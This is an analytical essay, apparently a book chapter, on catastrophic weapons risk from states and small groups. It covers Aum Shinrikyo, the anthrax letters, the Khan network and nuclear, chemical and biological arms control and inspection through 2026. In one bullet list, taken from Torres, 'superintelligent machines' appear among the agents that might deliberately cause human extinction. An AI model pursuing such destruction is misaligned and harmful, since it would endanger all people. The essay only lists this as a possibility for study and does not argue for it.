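Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, came closer than any other private group to having a weapons programme like a state's. It had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run from several hundred million dollars to $1 billion. A trained chemist ran its chemical work and a former graduate student in virology ran its biological work. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group must bring about the apocalypse, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023). The group began trying to kill on a large scale after losing a parliamentary election in 1990. It also sought nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes.

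Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed. Between 1990 and 1995, members released what they hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo several times, but as far as investigators know, nobody fell ill. At least one of the strains they used was harmless.

Aum's chemical work was more successful. In June 1994 the group killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and an eighth victim died years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the deaths at 13. Other counts range from 12 to 14 because the authorities added victims later.

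Aum's failures with chemical and biological weapons show that money and university degrees were not enough in the 1990s. Making these weapons also took practical skill that people gain only through years of work, and to keep the work secret, Aum gave it only to a few members Asahara trusted. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, judged that chemical weapons were easier for such a group to make than biological ones. They also warned that a group with enough time may learn from its mistakes.

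That warning is one reason the Aum case is not very reassuring. One better-trained recruit might have changed the outcome, and a similar group today could pay outside companies to do work that Aum's members had to do themselves.

The case is also weak evidence for universal surveillance, because ordinary police work could probably have stopped Aum earlier. The group had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, its neighbours had complained about it for years, and by late 1994 police had found traces of sarin's by-products near one of its compounds. The police hesitated to move against a legally registered religion, and after the Matsumoto attack they suspected a local man whose wife had been badly injured in it. They finally raided Aum two days after the subway attack.

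### Skills and materials from state programmes

Someone inside a government laboratory can avoid most of the problems that defeated Aum. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a Swiss project on research security called the attack the only large-scale misuse of life science research so far.

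The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, whom the government later paid millions of dollars. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care but could not by itself prove their origin. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. His guilt is therefore probable but unproven. If the FBI is right, a scientist in a government defence programme used anthrax from its laboratory to carry out the deadliest biological attack on Americans in modern times.

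The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a much larger trade. He took designs for uranium enrichment from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign businessmen sold equipment and know-how to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The trade collapsed after Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the following February, saying he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan later withdrew the confession. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute, but either they lost control of their most sensitive technology for over a decade or they lied about selling it.

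All of Khan's known customers were governments. Buying from him saved them years of research, but they still needed factories, engineers and a great deal of money to make a bomb. A terrorist group with the same plans would have been much further from building one.

After 1991 many people feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills. Western governments, Japan and Russia opened a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of them to do civilian research. In a survey of about 600 Russian scientists published in 2005, roughly one in five said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. A few reportedly did work for Iran, but there is no good evidence of the mass departure that governments had feared. The grants, family ties and the difficulty of starting again abroad may all have helped prevent it.

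In a 2022 issue of CTC Sentinel, a West Point journal on terrorism, the historian Audrey Kurth Cronin expects the most important new biological risks to come largely from scientists with questionable motives, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. Many of these scientists work in government laboratories.

### Who would press the button

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) complains that researchers list dangerous technologies in detail but lump their potential users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". As a test, Torres asks who would deliberately press a button that would destroy the world if everyone on Earth had one.

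To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to want everybody else to die and be willing to die too. This rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to rule a territory or change a society and need people to be alive in it. Torres lists five types of agent that might still cause an existential catastrophe, by which Torres means extinction or a permanent and severe decline in human life:

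- superintelligent machines
- people with private grievances, such as school shooters
- extreme environmentalists who regard humanity as a plague
- religious groups that want to hasten the end of the world
- rogue states, which are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to kill everyone

Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Even Aum taught that its followers would survive the coming war. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the attack, thought they expected others to start that war and hoped to rebuild the world afterwards. But devastation, as Bostrom defines it, requires much less than extinction, and a group that expected to survive could still kill a billion people.

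The test also covers only deliberate harm. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing the button by accident. The chance that at least one does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows that wide access can be dangerous even if nobody means any harm, and good character does little to prevent mistakes.

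Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that some individuals will always want to destroy humanity. They find some comfort in that one person can do much less than a team, and few ideologies give a team a shared reason to end the world. Most of the people in Bostrom's residual would also never meet each other to form a team.

They describe three ways in which terrorists could cause extinction or a global collapse:

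- A direct or indirect attack, for example with an engineered disease or by tricking nuclear powers into war. This would take extraordinary skill.
- Sabotage of a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. This might need only modest means, but would matter only if an asteroid was already on its way.
- Unintended damage, as when a government reacts to an attack by banning research that would have stopped a later epidemic. This too depends on a long run of bad luck.

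They judge all this extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. An attack on that scale would need expertise and resources far beyond those of even a state-sponsored terrorist group. But they wrote this in 2023, and added that advances such as artificial intelligence might lower the barriers considerably. They also set a higher threshold than Bostrom does, so their conclusion is less reassuring about an attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity.

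### Why fewer steps would favour small groups

There are about 200 states and more than eight billion individuals, but states are the larger danger today because making a weapon of mass destruction takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at any of them has no weapon.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled biological risk in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assumed that powerful actors are rare, that weak ones are very common, and that power improves the chance of success at each step of an attack. In their model, the culprit behind an attack would probably be powerful, but weak actors quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

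A cruder version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five governments and 5,000 small groups try to make the same weapon, and each government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, while each group has a 30 per cent chance. If the weapon takes *n* steps, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.9ⁿ for governments and 5,000 × 0.3ⁿ for groups.

| Steps needed | Governments that succeed | Groups that succeed |
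|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 135 |

Groups overtake governments once the weapon needs six steps or fewer. They also do so with ten steps if their chance of success at each step rises from 30 to a little over 45 per cent. An insider can skip steps. A group that obtained a nearly finished weapon with only two steps left would have a 9 per cent chance of success, compared with about one in 170,000 if it started from the beginning.

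The table counts finished weapons, but governments may never use theirs. If every group that built a weapon attacked someone, but only one in a hundred governments that built one did, groups would carry out slightly more attacks even at ten steps. The claim that states are more dangerous therefore rests partly on how many weapons they can build and on the chance of accidents, theft and war. It would be weaker if deterrence worked as well as Waltz believed.

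Researchers disagree about how quickly the barriers to making biological weapons are falling. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center says that only states once had the resources to develop these weapons, but that the skill and money required are falling. The EA Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was lacking, and that many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe if AI or other tools made it easy. By contrast, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) lists the idea that amateur biologists will equip terrorists as one of the field's "myths". Kallenborn and Ackerman cite a National Academies study that found serious obstacles to making new pathogens but concluded that most could be overcome in time.

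Past attacks cannot establish whether bioterrorism has been rare because few people are able to carry it out or because few want to. Thousands of scientists already work with dangerous microbes, so if many of them had wanted to kill at random, there should have been more attacks like the anthrax letters. The rarity of such attacks suggests that Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, is small among experts. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because laboratories screen their staff and few people who want to kill would train for ten years to do it.

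Sandberg and Nelson's model also suggests a narrower remedy than watching everybody. If some steps in an attack are harder than others, the hardest one does most to hold attackers back, so governments should be especially careful not to let it become easy. Bostrom gives the example of having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories no longer need their own machines. He regards this as only partial protection, because the next dangerous invention may have no such bottleneck.

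### Whether the residual can shrink

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and treats it as more fixed than it is. Ćirković thinks that totalitarian movements and governments create many of its members. He names the effect after a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes programmes to turn such people away from violence and policies to keep totalitarianism from spreading. He also fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes society more oppressive, oppression makes more people want to destroy it, and governments respond with more surveillance.

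His main evidence is a novel, and the real cases are mixed. Aum formed in a democracy, and the Unabomber and the school shooters on Torres's list grew up in democracies. But oppressive states also make it hard for private groups to organise and for outsiders to learn about them, so the list may be biased. The vicious circle is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom's reply would be that even halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. That estimate applies once a technology has made mass killing easy. The result is different while success is still unlikely. Suppose that one success is enough for disaster and that the residual would produce on average *k* successes in a given period, each independent of the others. The chance of disaster is then 1 − e⁻ᵏ, and halving the residual halves *k*:

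| Expected successes (*k*) | Chance of disaster | After halving the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

Ćirković's proposal therefore makes most sense now, while the weapons are hard to make, and would achieve little after the kind of discovery Bostrom fears. Bostrom accepts a similar view for the first few years of a new technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse it. Careful screening of the people who work there could then reduce the risk considerably. The Ivins case suggests that governments could improve their screening, since a panel that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

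### How the two dangers compare

On present evidence, states are the larger danger, probably by a wide margin. The size of that margin is unknown because neither states nor small groups have yet devastated civilization. If states were ten times as dangerous as small groups, the break-even multiplier in the earlier model would fall to 1.09, so surveillance that made governments even a tenth more dangerous would do more harm than good. If a discovery made small groups ten times as dangerous as states, the multiplier would rise to 10, and a good deal of government abuse might be worth tolerating.

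The two dangers also overlap more than they do in the model. Several of the attacks that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe would use a state's own power to cause global harm, such as a false missile warning or an insider misdirecting an asteroid mission. They add that governments might respond to a terrorist attack with surveillance that later rulers could use to impose a dictatorship. Keeping fewer warheads on alert and controlling government laboratories more strictly would reduce the danger from states and from people who might exploit them, while monitoring the general public would do little to reduce either.

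Researchers do not always focus on the threats best supported by the evidence. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author. They complain that work on AI and biological weapons concentrates on the lone terrorist with a virus and leaves the threats from states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". The lone terrorist may one day deserve most of the attention, if a few more of the steps disappear.

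## What treaties, inspection and renunciation have achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today. By 2023 governments had destroyed all the chemical stockpiles they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most countries never wanted such weapons, so the useful evidence comes from governments that had them or were trying to get them.

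### An international owner for uranium

The first official plan for controlling the atomic bomb went much further than any later treaty. Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, published it in March 1946 as the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

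*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a ban on atomic weapons would not hold, even with inspectors, as long as countries kept plants that they could quickly turn to making bombs. It therefore started from the principle that nations must not carry out intrinsically dangerous work themselves. A new Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, and countries could do only safer work, under licence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this would have made verification fairly simple, because a government would break the rules just by having its own enrichment plant, and inspectors would not need to work out what the plant was for.

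The financier Bernard Baruch made one major change to the plan, adding enforcement, before he presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan's drafters had deliberately left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. In the speech reprinted as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block punishment.

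Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. States with atomic bombs would destroy them within three months of ratification, and each government would pass laws to punish violations on its own territory. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed first and then relied on the Soviet government to enforce the ban at home. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and told Washington that inspection was the basic issue.

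### Who would go first

The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they could not agree on the order of steps. Under the American plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge to an international authority first, then its plants and nuclear material, and its weapons last. The authority would meanwhile survey the world's uranium, so foreigners would enter the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any bombs.

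Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who had advised his country's delegation at the talks, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* why neither side would go first. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret, partly as protection against an American atomic attack, and the survey would have revealed them. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to balance the Soviet army in Europe. If the plan had broken down after the survey, the Americans would have had bombs and a list of targets. If Gromyko's plan had broken down after American disarmament, the Soviet Union would have had the larger army and perhaps a secret bomb. Each side's preferred transition would therefore have endangered the other, even if both had meant to complete it.

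The plan to remove the veto over punishments made Soviet fears worse. On the twelve-member commission, only Poland supported the Soviet Union. A body of rivals can restrain its strongest members, but to Soviet leaders this one looked like an American alliance with the power to punish. On 30 December the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

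The Soviet position did change. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. In June 1947 Gromyko offered a commission whose inspectors could enter atomic plants, check stocks and investigate suspected violations. Countries would have kept their own plants, much as they later did under the NPT. Goldschmidt thinks such a treaty, if every country had joined, could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. In mid-1948 the United States had only about two dozen bombs, too few for it to hide a significant number.

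That is probably too hopeful. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up a few days before the December vote. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. His recollection is late, but it fits what both governments were doing. In the summer of 1946 Congress cut off atomic cooperation with other countries, including Britain, which secretly decided the following January to make its own weapons.

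The 1946 plans are still evidence that governments will consider a powerful world authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Goldschmidt remembers the Western experts on the commission as completely convinced that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands, though most of their governments did not share that conviction.

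### Counting plutonium

The NPT is much closer to the Soviet proposal of 1947 than to the American plan. Countries keep their own nuclear plants, and members without nuclear weapons promise to use theirs only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that they do. In 2025 the inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

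The system resembles a financial audit. Each government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. For a given period, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". It should be close to zero, but not exactly zero, because measurements of nuclear material are never perfect.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It aims to do so in time for other governments to respond, and the target for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium is about a month.

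The loss of one significant quantity of plutonium is hard to detect at a large plant. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If that is one standard deviation, and inspectors set their alarm to go off 5 per cent of the time when nothing is missing, the loss of one significant quantity raises the chance of an alarm only to about 6 per cent. About 263 kilograms would have to be missing for the chance to reach 95 per cent.

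More frequent checks help, because the same plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, and a 1 per cent error in that is less than 7 kilograms. But if an instrument reads slightly low every month, the errors add up. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and their own instruments, and may stay at a large plant all year. The limits of measurement were clear in 2003, when Japan announced that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after reviewing their estimates of losses in waste and decay. There is no evidence that anyone took any of it.

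Inspectors cannot open every container either. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, five of which have false labels, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

so they find at least one about 68 per cent of the time. They would have to open 45 containers for a 95 per cent chance. Even 68 per cent may be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, arming gained a state one point, so with this chance of detection a penalty of about 1.5 points, which other governments would have to impose, would cancel the gain.

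### Iraq's hidden programme

Accurate checks on declared nuclear material do not detect weapons work done elsewhere. Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre and found the declared material in order. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ several thousand people. Some of them worked at the same research centre, in buildings the inspectors did not enter.

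After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to make a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

The Security Council gave the IAEA much greater powers in Iraq after the Gulf War. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. That September inspectors found documents describing the weapons programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The agency later removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and destroyed the main facilities. Its powers depended on Iraq's military defeat and severe sanctions, which no ordinary treaty can reproduce.

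In 1997 the IAEA's members responded to Iraq's secret nuclear programme with the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose whether to accept. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and collect dust and soil, which may contain traces of secret work. Roughly 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It makes hiding a programme harder, but the countries that worry inspectors most can stay out or stop applying it, as Iran has done twice.

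### Accusers who ignored the inspectors

In the winter of 2002–03, inspectors returned to Iraq while the United States and Britain prepared to invade. The two governments said Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence of a revived programme.

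ElBaradei also reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. They contained mistakes that IAEA staff could find by searching the internet. He said that aluminium tubes American officials had linked to uranium enrichment were more likely to be for rockets, as specialists at the US Department of Energy had argued. Nine days later Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

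Investigators disagreed about how far this was dishonest. A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's weapons, but found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions. Its remit did not include how politicians used the intelligence. A Senate committee examined that question in 2008 and found, over the objections of several Republican members, that senior officials had presented some disputed claims as settled facts. The agencies' mistake was partly understandable, given Iraq's earlier lies. It was much harder to excuse the governments for invading when inspectors with good access were contradicting them.

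Outside verification reached the right conclusion about Iraq's weapons but did not protect the country from invasion. In April 2003 North Korea's government, which had its own reasons for making the argument, said the war showed that a country needed a powerful deterrent and could not rely on inspections to keep it safe.

### North Korea

In North Korea, inspectors caught a violation, but other governments could not agree on a strong enough response. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Samples they took at its main nuclear site suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

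North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT after talks with the United States. In 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT the following month and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006.

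Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but enforcement was difficult. China opposed strong sanctions, an American attack might have started a war that destroyed Seoul, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave at three months' notice. The negotiations were not a complete failure, because the freeze limited the amount of plutonium available for weapons while it lasted.

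### Iran's closed sites

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities in Iran. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces how the IAEA's findings led to Security Council sanctions and then to a 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to break the limits the following year as American sanctions tightened.

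On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further to reach weapons grade. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium survive at one site but cannot verify this.

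The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. They had been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium for about 17 months, though they aim to do so every month. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Arab News, reports that the agency has told its members it cannot conclude that no nuclear material has been diverted from peaceful use. This does not mean the agency has found that Iran is making a bomb.

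On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the council. A similar report in 2006 did lead to binding demands and later to sanctions. Iran's ambassador said damage from the strikes made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle remains.

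In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. He also said Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

Eslami has an obvious interest in blaming others, and Iran had failed to answer the agency's questions for years before it was bombed. But the Soviet Union also worried, in 1946, that inspectors' knowledge could help an attacker. Governments that expect their declared sites to become targets have more reason to hide new ones. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in June that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026).

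### Why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The chemical treaty created the OPCW, which Wasil and colleagues describe as modelled on the IAEA and which now has 193 members. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which they destroyed while inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 because the work was expensive and communities near the sites worried about safety.

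The destruction of chemical weapons is probably the largest verified destruction of a class of weapons in history, but it covers only what governments declared. Syria kept some weapons back, and Novichok was used in Salisbury less than a year after Russia said it had no chemical weapons left.

For such cases, the CWC lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

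A government that suspects cheating has several reasons to hesitate before demanding an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they cleared it, and may demand an inspection of its accuser in return. The power to demand inspections might still discourage some cheating, but violators have less to fear from it the longer it goes unused.

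The BWC gives its members much less:

| | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical (CWC) | Biological (BWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| Routine checks | Declared nuclear material | Declared stocks and certain chemical plants | None |
| Access to suspected sites | Wider under the Additional Protocol | Challenge inspections, never used | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Who can impose penalties | Governments, often through the Security Council | Governments, often through the Security Council | Governments, often through the Security Council |

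Biological weapons are much harder to check for. Inspectors can weigh plutonium or nerve agent, but a living organism can reproduce, so there is no significant quantity to look for. Thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories use equipment that would also suit a weapons programme.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make a large programme harder to hide. The visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories in the 1990s support both sides, because they produced strong suspicions but no proof.

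Members of the Biological Weapons Convention resumed discussing verification after a 2022 conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Prior (2026) noted in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls this a "defining test" for the convention, because science is moving faster than the talks.

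Some proposals would require less of governments than inspection would. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, summarises discussions UNIDIR has held on scientific advice and practical tools. Scientific advisers could keep the convention's members up to date without entering anyone's laboratory, but without that access they would be unlikely to catch a state that was cheating. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to farming and equipment, and risks that AI makes worse. A broader agreement might be more useful, but it would give governments more to disagree about, and the convention's members decide by consensus.

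### Why some governments gave weapons up

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. His advisers thought these weapons added little to American power, because the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Public opinion had turned against the wider programme in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near a chemical weapons testing ground in Utah.

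The renunciation removed an arsenal, but even in this case control was imperfect. In 1975 the director of the CIA told a Senate committee that the agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a Washington laboratory, against the president's orders.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them around the start of 1990. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians also think the government did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. De Klerk did not mention this when he explained the decision, and officials destroyed many of the programme's papers before he made the programme public.

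South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not tell its parliament about the bombs until March 1993. IAEA inspectors then compared years of operating records with the uranium that remained. The figures did not match exactly, but the inspectors found nothing to suggest that South Africa had hidden any uranium. They could judge this because the government let them go wherever they asked. The same discrepancies would have looked much more suspicious if the government had not cooperated.

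Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but none of them promised to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the nuclear weapons it gave up. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably protect it from Russia. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about his part in it.

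Others point out that Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might have gained control of some of the weapons in time, but it was poor and had no complete industry for maintaining them. If it had kept them, it would have lost Western help and might have provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s. Nobody can know whether an arsenal would have deterred Russia later. The case much more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a written assurance is worth little if nobody has agreed to enforce it. Libya's experience supports the same conclusion. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

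### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence can explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, but it explains less well why nuclear states have held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this to a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that using the weapons is wrong. She found that the taboo limited even leaders who disliked it. In the 1950s Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the public saw atomic weapons as different from other weapons, and he wanted to change that view. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, instead describes a tradition of non-use. He argues that leaders mainly worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent that others might follow.

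Surveys suggest the public's objection to using nuclear weapons is weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. The options were a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack, even when it would kill two million civilians. Survey respondents do not have to live with the consequences, and a president might be more reluctant. But if voters would react this way in a real war, public opinion may do little to restrain leaders.

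The taboo on nuclear weapons has always applied more to using them than to preparing to use them, as the American war plan of 1961 shows. If leaders held back mainly because the weapons were of little use in smaller wars, restraint could end when somebody finds a use for them, but it might survive if leaders held back because they thought using them was wrong. Until then, leaders would behave much the same for either reason, so we cannot tell from eighty years without nuclear war which explanation is right.

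### When restraint held

The earlier condition for deterring a cheat was that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain. These cases suggest adding two terms. Let *W* be what a forbidden weapon is worth to a government, *d* the chance that others punish it if it cheats, *f* the chance that they punish it even if it complies, *F* the penalty, and *R* a reward that it receives only for complying. Compliance is the better choice when

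(*d* − *f*)·*F* + *R* > *W*

The American renunciation of biological weapons needed no inspectors because the weapons were worth almost nothing to the United States. Nuclear weapons became less valuable to South Africa as the war in Angola ended, while ending its isolation became worth more. North Korea's government valued a bomb more than anything others were willing to offer or threaten, so detecting its programme was not enough to stop it. Iran lost most of the reward for limiting its nuclear programme when the United States left the 2015 agreement. Iraq after 1991 faced so much outside pressure that its government gave up its weapons even though it hated inspections.

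Iraq also shows why *f* matters. If cheating is worth 1 point and others punish 68 per cent of cheats, a penalty of about 1.5 points is enough to deter cheating, provided they never punish the innocent. If they also punish 30 per cent of the innocent, the penalty has to exceed about 2.6 points. False accusations weaken a ban much as poor inspections do, because both leave a government with less to gain from being honest.

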